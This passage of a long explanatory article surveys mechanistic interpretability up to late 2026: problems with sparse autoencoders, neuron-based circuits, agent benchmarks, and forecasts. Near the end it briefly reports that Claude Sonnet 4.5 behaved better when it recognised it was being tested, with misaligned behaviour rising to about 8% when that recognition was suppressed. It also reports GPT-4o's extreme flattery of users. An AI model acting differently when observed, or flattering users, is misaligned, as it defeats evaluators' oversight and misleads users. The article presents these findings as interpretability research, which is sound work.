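SAEs were the standard tool for about two years. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how enthusiasm in 2023 turned into confusion by 2024 and 2025. Different teams got different features from the same model. Features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. A feature for "God", for example, might be active on any awe-inspiring passage, or on text with no logical connection to God.

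In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues published results from SAEs trained on transformers with random weights. These models had learned nothing, but their SAE features got automatic interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. This can happen because even a random network gives the word "bridge" its own pattern of activations, so an SAE can find a "bridge" feature that comes from the text rather than from training. Features in trained models may still be real, but a high score isn't enough to show that the model learned them.

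SAEs also did poorly in practical tests. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs detected harmful requests less well than simple probes, particularly when the requests were unlike those in the training data. The team then moved most of its effort to other work. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs had no advantage over ordinary logistic regression on 113 classification tasks. In AxBench, a comparison of methods for steering a model's behaviour, simple baselines beat SAEs, although Stanford's *Methodological disaster zone* pairs it with a reply whose title claims that SAEs can beat the baselines.

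These comparisons cover only part of what SAEs are for. An SAE may reveal something researchers hadn't thought to look for, as with the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, whereas training a probe requires labelled examples of what they are looking for. Researchers also haven't abandoned SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) includes a new variety and calls SAEs a valuable tool.

### Splitting up the weights, and looking for shapes

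Some researchers responded by changing what they decompose. In January 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights instead of its activations:

$$\theta \approx \sum_c P_c$$

Here $\theta$ is the full list of weights and each $P_c$ is a component of the same length. The components are trained to be simple and to add up to $\theta$, with as few as possible needed for any one input. The method is attractive because there is no reconstruction error when the sum is exact. The first tests used only toy networks whose mechanisms were already known.

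Other researchers study the geometry of activations. An SAE treats features as separate directions, but some concepts form a curve. In the helix account of addition in Llama 3.1, for example, numbers lie on circles. An SAE might split such a circle into ten digit features, and a list of those features wouldn't show the circle.

Feucht and colleagues have since identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that perform base-10 addition (2026 study, summarised in Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*). The model uses the same neurons for sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. The neurons fall into groups with different periods, like the circles of the helix. This makes it more likely that the helix and the "bag of heuristics", the other account of Llama's arithmetic, describe the same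 mechanism.

### Circuits made of neurons

The return to neurons began in earnest with *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in November 2025. The paper questioned the comparison that had made SAEs look necessary for tracing circuits.

Earlier circuit studies compared SAE features with a feed-forward layer's outputs rather than its neurons. The layer multiplies its neurons' activations $h$ by a matrix, so each output mixes all the neurons. When Arora and colleagues used $h$ itself, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

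They also changed how they chose the neurons. For a pair of inputs such as $x$ = "The parents" and $x'$ = "The parent", each neuron $v$ gets the score

$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for "are" over "is". A neuron scores highly if its activation differs between the inputs and if changing it would affect the choice. To calculate the gradient more reliably, the researchers replaced the network's non-linear steps with linear approximations, but they tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

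About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on four kinds of subject–verb agreement. Circuits of SAE features from Llama Scope were no smaller for the same performance, so much of the SAEs' apparent advantage on this task came from a poor baseline.

Arora and colleagues then asked the chat version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a question Anthropic had traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku using transcoder features. They found 257 influential neurons, 23 of which fell into six groups that matched Anthropic's, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed "Texas", for instance, the model named another state's capital. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron could usually switch the answer from the capital to the state.

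The two studies agree impressively well, given their different models and units. But the researchers hand-picked the 23 neurons for their particularly meaningful descriptions, leaving out more than 90% of those the search found. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. For verb agreement, a circuit with over 80% faithfulness had about 100,000 connections.

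### Cammarata's 90%

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern language models already have understandable meanings, a claim he also makes about the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1. His main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. About 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and he and his colleagues didn't yet understand the other 2 to 4%.

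A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In most recent models, a neuron multiplies two readings of its input:

$$a = \sigma(g)\,u$$

where $g$ and $u$ are two weighted sums of the residual stream and $\sigma$ is the non-linear function. The result can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* shows that the two signs respond to nearly perpendicular directions. A neuron can therefore have one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative.

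Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes another example, a neuron that looked like an arbitrary mixture at first. It was active on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found more "pr" words. This is better evidence than a label chosen to fit everything, because "pr" was already the obvious description before he decoded anything.

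He also suggests that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding one worrying part, since each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing. If he is right, the later milestones are closer than they look, but he calls the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative".

Goodfire, where Cammarata works, sells interpretability products for language models and the life sciences. IBTimes UK puts its February valuation at $1.25 billion. The company benefits if people believe networks can be understood. It has less reason to favour neurons in particular, since it used to sell access to SAE features. The companies that produced the SAE results also had interests of their own.

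### Three tests of neurons

Goodfire published more detailed evidence on 10 November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, are sparse, describable and predictable.

For sparsity, they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts that the model selects for each token. The loss rose by 2.9%. With the illustrative exponent used earlier for GPT-4, that is equivalent to

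$$1.029^{20} \approx 1.8$$

times less training compute. So the weak activations matter, but much less than their number suggests. The neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range.

For the second test, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Judging neurons by their role in the network is better than looking for a common theme in the text that activates them, because it depends less on the judge's imagination. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

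AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and other models tried to use them:

- Given a description, a judge could tell whether the neuron would be active in a passage with 95% accuracy, compared with random text.
- Simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage from ablating a neuron, as a share of the most that this procedure could repair. This covers only strong activations.
- The descriptions allowed a model to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

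Random text is an easy comparison, because a judge with only a rough idea of the topic can do well. Accuracy also depends on how often the neuron is active. Suppose that it is active in 1% of passages and the judge is right 95% of the time on both active and inactive ones. Then only

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 16\%$$

of the passages it flags would really activate the neuron. The simulation result is stronger evidence, since the description has to reproduce something the model uses. Even so, these descriptions are probably far better than those of 2023.

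### Transcoder features that are really neurons

Some of the best independent support comes from Anthropic, which did more than any other company to popularise features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* is by Stepan Shabalin, who was on the company's fellowship programme, and Mateusz Piotrowski, who works there. They examined 13 public transcoders and found that many learned features were near-copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output weights.

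These neuron features were most common in later layers. In the late layers of Gemma 3, their share of all feature activations rose from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest. They made up only 6% to 37% of the features in the dictionary, but they were active far more often than the others.

The other features varied more between training runs and stayed closer to their random starting values. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the original layer, which is a little too strong, because some of the other features also had close matches in a second training run. In a dictionary of 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. In the largest dictionary, which had a million features, 22,000 had a close match, and fewer than half of those were neuron features. About 98% of the features in that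 dictionary had no close match, which is a serious problem for anyone who hoped to use it as a list of the model's parts.

Transcoders are still better than neurons for some purposes. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for features that detect particular two-word phrases, and found that the best transcoder feature was active on the right phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was. Transcoders also did better in early layers. In a separate project, Shone and Dunlap found neurons useful for comparing models before and after fine-tuning, so Goodfire's work is not the only evidence in favor of neurons.

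### How clean is clean?

Counting poles shows how much Nanda's objection to Cammarata's loose definition of a single meaning could matter. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles have one main job in only 81% of neurons. Even then, the two jobs may be unrelated, and earlier researchers would have called such a neuron polysemantic. The audit also gives most weight to strong activations.

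Shabalin and Piotrowski's results support part of this objection. They measured how well a judge could tell examples of one unit from examples of another. The judge did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the examples were the units' strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when the examples came from the whole range. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a less favorable result for ordinary neurons. In a model built to use few neurons at a time, descriptions of neurons predicted with 87% accuracy whether they would be active. That was a 43% improvement on an ordinary model with the same loss, so the ordinary model must have scored about 61%, when guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions, and better ones might have raised both scores.

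The defence of focusing on a neuron's strong activations is that they account for most of its effect. The ablation test suggests this is reasonable for typical text, but the argument is weaker for rare behaviour, which barely affects the average loss.

Nanda's other objection, that neurons may do something different in combination, is harder to answer. A model with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs of neurons, and far more combinations of three or more. Nobody can check them all, and a catalogue of single neurons doesn't show which combinations matter. IBTimes UK quotes Nanda as calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

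A newer study from Goodfire takes on combinations directly. Shilov and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that work together:

1. For each of 10 million prompts, they found the five most influential neurons in each layer at the last token.
2. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than chance would predict, and divided the resulting network into groups of up to 128.
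3. On 10 million new prompts, they checked whether removing a group changed the prediction, and whether keeping it while removing the other neurons in the same layers preserved the prediction. A few neurons that are active almost everywhere stayed in place.

One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The neurons are in six layers, which contain 86,016 neurons in total. Removing any one of the six neurons has almost no effect because the others compensate, so a researcher who tested them separately could conclude that none of them matters.

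Shilov and colleagues found thousands of groups of neurons, but these explained at least one layer's contribution to the prediction on only 10.3% of the new prompts. When a group had to explain the contributions of at least 12 of the model's 32 layers, the figure fell to 3.3%. The search may have missed groups that would explain some of the remaining prompts. Others may involve computation that no small group of neurons can explain, in which case labelled neurons wouldn't lead to simple accounts of most behaviour.

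### A little-known test of 23 models

The companion paper's sparsity results come from one model. On 28 November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measured how many of its strongest neurons each model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

| Dense family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
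|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In all four families, the share of neurons needed fell as models got larger, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the total number of neurons grew by a factor of 36, so larger models needed more neurons per token.

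The post also questions Goodfire's own figure of 7.8%. Tigges and colleagues kept that share of the neurons in the selected experts, but they left untouched another expert that runs on every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. If all active neurons are equally eligible for removal, it needs 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the models route tokens to experts, though inneratom-ai hasn't checked this in Goodfire's model.

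This was the pseudonymous account's first post on LessWrong, an online forum. It had no comments, and no outside researcher had confirmed the results. The figures are at least consistent with each other, and anyone can repeat the test because the models are public. But the data don't fully support the title. A model that uses 286,000 neurons on a token could still have one clear meaning for each, and Cammarata expects larger models to have narrower neurons, so a rising number is consistent with his view. The promised follow-up will test the labels, which is more directly relevant to the 90%.

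The number of neurons matters more to someone who wants to follow a computation from start to finish. At one neuron a minute, a person would need about two and a half working years to read the labels of the 286,000 neurons for one token. Arora and colleagues needed only 200 neurons because they were explaining one choice between two verb forms, and because they set the other neurons to their average values instead of zero. A small circuit can explain a narrow question like this even if explaining everything the model does takes a very large one.

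### Which conclusions survived

| Earlier conclusion | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 builds curve detectors from simpler ones | Survived | Hand-written weights reproduce them, whatever the theory of features |
| Claude finds a state capital through an intermediate "Texas" step | Survived as an algorithm | Arora and colleagues found the same steps in Llama, using neurons |
| Llama adds using simple numerical patterns | Survived, with additions | Later work found neurons for the same kind of patterns |
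| Almost no neurons in GPT-2 XL have a describable meaning | Reinterpreted | Poor descriptions probably explain much of the failure |
| Transcoder features are different units from neurons | Reinterpreted | Many features in late layers are near-copies of neurons |
| Polysemantic neurons are evidence of superposition | Disputed | Related meanings may explain many of them, but not necessarily all |
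| Circuits of neurons must be far larger than circuits of SAE features | Abandoned for verb agreement | The baseline wasn't made of neurons |
| A high automatic score shows that an SAE found something the model learned | Abandoned | Random models get similar scores |

The conclusions that survived are mostly about how a network carries out a particular task, and researchers had tested them by intervening on it. Most of the conclusions that changed were about what the network's parts are or how many of them are interpretable. This is roughly what one would expect, since the percentage of interpretable parts depends on how researchers divide the network. If ablating a component changes an answer, that remains true whatever people call the component.

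### Does the count start again?

A new method can undo progress towards a milestone, though the delay is still measured from the model's release. The dates for first explained behaviours are fairly unlikely to change, because the interventions behind them still work. A catalogue of parts is much more likely to need redoing, because it labels a particular set of units and a new method may use different ones.

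Researchers had used SAEs on language models for only about two years when Arora and colleagues argued for using neurons. If cataloguing a model's units takes longer than that, researchers may switch to a different kind of unit before they finish. Automation reduces this risk, because agents can label a new set of units much faster than people can.

The return to neurons shortens the wait for the first tools. Anyone with a model's weights has its neurons on release day and doesn't have to train a dictionary of features, though the neurons still need descriptions. Choi and colleagues published automatic descriptions of Llama 3.1 8B's neurons in October 2024, when most researchers preferred features. Arora and colleagues used those descriptions a year later to interpret the Dallas circuit.

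Some of the work on features should be reusable in the same way. Where a transcoder feature closely matches a neuron, researchers can try the feature's label on the neuron, though the feature tends to be active on only some of the text that activates the neuron. Such features account for most of the activity in the late layers of the largest Gemma 3 model. They are much rarer in early layers, so researchers would have to redo most of the labelling there.

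## Tests of AI agents and expert forecasts on whether the delay will shrink

One person would need centuries to check the labels in a large suite of features, so the later milestones probably depend on how much of the work AI agents can take over. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, planning an experiment, writing code, reading the results and deciding what to try next. In 2026, several groups tested agents on interpretability tasks. Most experts who have made forecasts about the field did so before these tests came out.

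### Small circuits with known answers

Agents are hard to grade because nobody knows the correct explanation of most circuits. In June 2026, Khan and colleagues avoided this by using 84 small transformers that carry out known programs, such as sorting, counting, or tracking what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Other researchers had made these transformers by compiling each program into weights and then retraining the result to resemble an ordinary model. The circuits have 163 components in total, about two each.

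The agent received a circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. It worked through the components one at a time:

1. It wrote code to look at the component's activations or attention patterns.
2. It proposed a role for the component.
3. It designed an intervention to test the proposal and ran it. If the result refuted the proposal, it tried again, up to three times.
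4. After the last component, it gave each one a label from a list of five, described what each one does, and worked out the task of the whole circuit.

Khan and colleagues ran the agent with four language models. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded all the descriptions, giving half marks for partly correct ones. The lower of the two grades counted.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
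|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Marks for descriptions | 46% | 58% | 59% | 25% |
| Tasks identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The labels are the easiest part. An agent that gave every component the most common label would get 44% right.

The three stronger models rarely proposed a role that didn't fit their observations. They failed more often when testing it. Some planned experiments covered only part of the claim, and some code crashed, often because of ordinary programming mistakes such as mismatched array sizes. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Better software for the agents might fix many of these errors.

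An agent can score well without testing its explanation. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing step, Claude's share of identified tasks fell from 75% to 65%, and GPT-5.4's from 63% to 60%. They also tried Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, on 31 of the circuits. It identified as many tasks as their own agent did with the same Claude model, but it intervened on the transformer in only 15 cases. In four cases it guessed the task from the examples without loading the transformer.

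Results on small circuits may also be a poor guide to results on real models. On Llama 3's circuit for adding three numbers, Claude described eight of the ten components correctly and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini described only one correctly, although it had written the best descriptions of the small circuits. It often assumed that a component caused the answer because its activity was correlated with the answer.

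### Answers from memory

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on six circuits that people had already explained, including GPT-2's indirect-object circuit. The agent used Claude Opus 4.1 and ran about 14 experiments or other tool calls per component. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one go. Both versions came fairly close to the published explanations, and the agent did no better than the version that couldn't run experiments.

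Memory could explain some of this success, because a language model's training text may include the papers that describe these circuits. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any results, it listed the exact heads and their roles. Its reports during the test had given little sign that it remembered the circuit, since it didn't mention recognising the task and most of its explanations didn't use the paper's terms. For a circuit in another model, it guessed an algorithm much like the published one before seeing any evidence.

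To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers spoiled the evidence. They shuffled the experimental results and mixed them with the real ones:

$$r' = (1 - \alpha)\, r_{\text{real}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{shuffled}}$$

An agent that answers from memory should be about as accurate when $\alpha$ is 0 as when $\alpha$ is 1 and the results are worthless. Claude's accuracy barely changed as $\alpha$ began to increase but fell substantially once $\alpha$ was above 0.7, so memory can't explain all of its success. The steady accuracy at lower values of $\alpha$ is harder to interpret, because Claude might have been using memory or might still have been able to see the pattern through the noise.

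A cleaner test uses circuits whose explanations the agent can't have read. The small transformers in Khan and colleagues' study meet this condition fairly well, and the team left out both versions of the indirect-object task because it is well known. The paper on three-number addition came out after the reported training cut-offs of the commercial models the team tested, so memory is unlikely to explain Claude's eight correct answers on that task.

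Published explanations can also be wrong or incomplete. Tigges and colleagues classified one attention head in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that correctly rejected the published label could therefore lose marks.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. It swaps the weights of two attention heads and measures how much the model's predictions change. If the heads do the same job, the change should be small. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance from the other heads in its group, and $b$ its average distance from the nearest other group. The score is

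$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

If $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.3, for example, the score is 0.67. Human experts' groups averaged between 0.02 and 0.21 on five circuits, random groups scored below −0.15, and the agent's groups were mostly close to zero. The test doesn't rule out that the agent remembered its groups, since a remembered grouping would score as well as a discovered one. It also doesn't check whether the descriptions are right.

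### Describing neurons with feedback

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. One agent writes a broad description from the passages that activate a neuron most strongly. Others split that description into separate conditions and group the similar ones, so a neuron can have several descriptions. The last agent repeatedly rewrites each description and sees after each attempt how well the new version predicts the neuron's real activations.

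The main comparison tested the system with and without the rewriting step. Rewriting raised the score, a correlation, by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, including from 0.33 to 0.39 in one layer of Llama. The highest score for any layer was 0.66, in Gemma. In a small sample of Llama neurons, scores levelled off after about five attempts. Even with feedback, the descriptions still miss a lot of what the neurons do.

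The system found about five meanings per neuron in Llama and two or three in the other models. Goodfire later reported that most neurons in a newer Qwen model have one dominant role, but the count depends heavily on how a method groups a neuron's responses.

### Faster labels and faster discoveries

In all of these tests, researchers chose a circuit or a neuron and asked the agent what it does. Agents that do this well would help catalogue a model's parts faster. But the researchers didn't ask any agent to find an unknown mechanism in a new model, or to work out how thousands of labelled parts interact.

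If describing parts makes up a share $p$ of the work, and agents do it $k$ times as fast, the total time falls from $T$ to

$$T' = T\left(1 - p + \frac{p}{k}\right)$$

Suppose again that a full account takes 60 months, and that half of that time is spent writing descriptions. Agents that wrote them 100 times as fast would cut the total only to just over 30 months, because the other work would still take 30. To finish within the recent seven-week interval between a model and its replacement, agents would have to speed up almost all of that other work too.

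AI agents may eventually shorten the delay. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes agents that outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic concludes that automating this kind of research is already practical. But an agent working on that problem can measure its success by how well the trained model performs. Researchers have not agreed on how to score a complete explanation of a mechanism, so an agent could more easily produce a wrong explanation that looks right.

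### Anthropic's goal for 2027

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had a goal of reaching "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, earlier than the 2030 to 2035 he bet on. He gave no probability of meeting the goal.

The goal is to detect problems, which might not require understanding the whole model. Amodei compares the tool he wants to a medical scan, and doctors can find a tumour without knowing how the whole brain works. He didn't define "most" or "reliably" in the goal. One way to measure progress would be to plant known faults in models and count how many the tools find. Anthropic has run a small exercise of this kind, in which several teams found a planted fault, some with the help of interpretability tools.

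Anthropic's later commitments have been more modest. In May 2026, its public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, included incorporating interpretability findings into its alignment assessments by 1 October. Anthropic also planned to validate its methods on deliberately misaligned models. On 19 October, it reported that all recent system cards included interpretability evidence, but it had done less testing with misaligned models than intended. It then retired the goal while considering which alignment goals work best.

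The roadmap, parts of which Anthropic keeps private, doesn't mention the 2027 goal or give a detection rate. Using interpretability in every assessment is progress, but it doesn't show how many problems the assessments miss.

### The ambitious view

Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's study of GPT-4's features, thinks researchers should still try to understand networks completely. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), he argues mainly that future AI will probably be very different from current models. People can judge whether a safety method will keep working if they know why it works. If they know only that it worked last time, they may get no warning before it fails.

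Gao's evidence comes from models that OpenAI trained to have very few connections. GPT-2's indirect-object circuit has 26 heads, each with 64 channels. He writes that in the new models, half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of similar complexity, and a person can often understand the circuit in a day. He hopes to build an interpretable model comparable to GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, and to use what researchers learn from it to build an interpretable GPT-2.

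This would not explain the original GPT-1 or GPT-2, though Gao guesses that researchers could extend the techniques to existing models. He gives no date and concedes that full understanding might be impossible. He also says that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of, which he takes as a sign that progress is measurable.

One commenter on Gao's post replies that no person could hold in mind all the detail that an AI system has absorbed from the world. Looking up only the part relevant to one question doesn't avoid this problem, because something elsewhere in the network might change the answer. For example, GPT-2 has backup heads that start to matter only when other heads fail. Another commenter defends ambitious research, saying it might succeed after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour.

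### The pragmatic view

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains why a Google DeepMind team gave up on complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. It also found that the errors of sparse autoencoders showed no sign of going away, and that most methods worked poorly on models that reason at length and use tools. The team now prefers narrower problems with measurable results, and wants its work to be useful within about ten years.

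Their best example is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's recognition that it was in a test. Its rate of misaligned behaviour, which had unexpectedly dropped to 0% in the existing tests, rose to about 8%. They used a single direction in the activations, which they found by comparing one pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers learned that the 0% was misleading even though they understood very little of the model.

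The Sonnet 4.5 audit, which Anthropic published in September 2025, also answers a complaint from inside the field. A month earlier, Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that he still couldn't point to an interpretability success story for safety. For example, when GPT-4o became extremely flattering to its users, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it without any public sign of help from interpretability.

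Nanda and colleagues don't claim that partial understanding will always be enough. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda recorded in July 2025, Robert Wiblin suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help if developers combine it with other safety techniques. Gao replies that many pragmatic methods will stop working at some point, and that their users may not know when. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that the approach could discourage important discoveries, because Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would be used. Nanda and colleagues accept ambitious work as one bet among several, and they disagree with their critics mainly about where an additional researcher would do the most good.

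### The sceptical view

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article on the website AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the field has the wrong goal. Meteorologists predict the weather without tracking every molecule, and AI models may also be complex systems, whose behaviour depends on countless weak interactions.

Their best argument is that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave things out. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If it captured everything the model does, developers could presumably build a far smaller model that does the same. The explanation would tend to omit rare cases, where many of the dangers are.

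They also review the field's record. In one example from 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a BERT neuron, but the pattern disappeared with a different set of texts. The work on Chinchilla took months and explained only part of one task. Their list omits Anthropic's attribution graphs, which had revealed the planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku seven weeks earlier, so their conclusion that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" was already too strong when they published it.

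Potts replies that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and can inspect everything in them, and that biologists haven't given up. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks research is hopeless, but it doesn't address the compression argument. A better reply is that an explanation can be long. Biology fills libraries, and researchers look up what they need. But if an account of a model were that long, perhaps no one person could learn from it how the whole model behaves, and missing one important entry could still be dangerous.

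Hendrycks and Hiscott support some work on a model's internals. They favour studying patterns across many neurons and using them to change behaviour. Anthropic did this when it suppressed the direction in Sonnet 4.5, so the sceptics and the pragmatists are closer in practice than their arguments suggest.

### What each forecast assumes

None of these authors gives a date for a whole-model account. Their expectations depend on different assumptions, which experiments could support or undermine.

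| View | Main assumption | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: reliable diagnosis in 5 to 10 years, perhaps too late | Pace of releases: very powerful AI may arrive before the tools are ready | The lead has changed about every seven weeks since early 2024 |
| Gao: full understanding is worth pursuing | Transfer between models: lessons from small, interpretable models will apply to large ones | Some algorithms recur in different models, but few individual neurons do |
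| Nanda and colleagues: partial understanding can be enough | Transfer of methods: tools that work on today's models will help with later ones | Simple steering worked on Sonnet 4.5, but no one can yet test it on much more capable models |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott: compact explanations will leave out too much | Agent quality: explanations have to be short enough for people, because agents won't make long ones usable | Agents can describe small circuits but often fail to test their descriptions |

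Much better agents would affect the ambitious and sceptical forecasts most. They could do the years of work that Gao's plan requires and search an explanation far too long for a person to read. People would then have to trust the agents' answers, which is a different kind of understanding from the one Gao hopes for. The pragmatic forecast would change less, because it already relies on simple methods.

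### Whether slower releases would help

Slower releases would give researchers more time before a model is overtaken, but wouldn't necessarily shorten the delay. If the time between new leading models doubled from seven weeks to fourteen, the lead would change about twice during a six-month study instead of nearly four times. The benefit is much smaller for research that aims to explain a whole model. GPT-2 still has no such explanation after more than seven years, so even one new leading model a year would have left researchers at least seven models behind.

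The delay might shrink if researchers spent the extra time on fewer models. It might also grow, because the agents they use improve through new releases. In Khan and colleagues' test, the best model identified more than three times as many tasks as the weakest.

Short pauses make little difference. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, but even the quickest explanation of a behaviour in Llama took almost three months. A pause in training also doesn't give outsiders access to a model's weights. In 2025, Amodei suggested that democracies with a one- or two-year lead in AI could spend part of that lead on interpretability before building more powerful systems. Anthropic plans to publish proposals on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, or explain why it decided not to.
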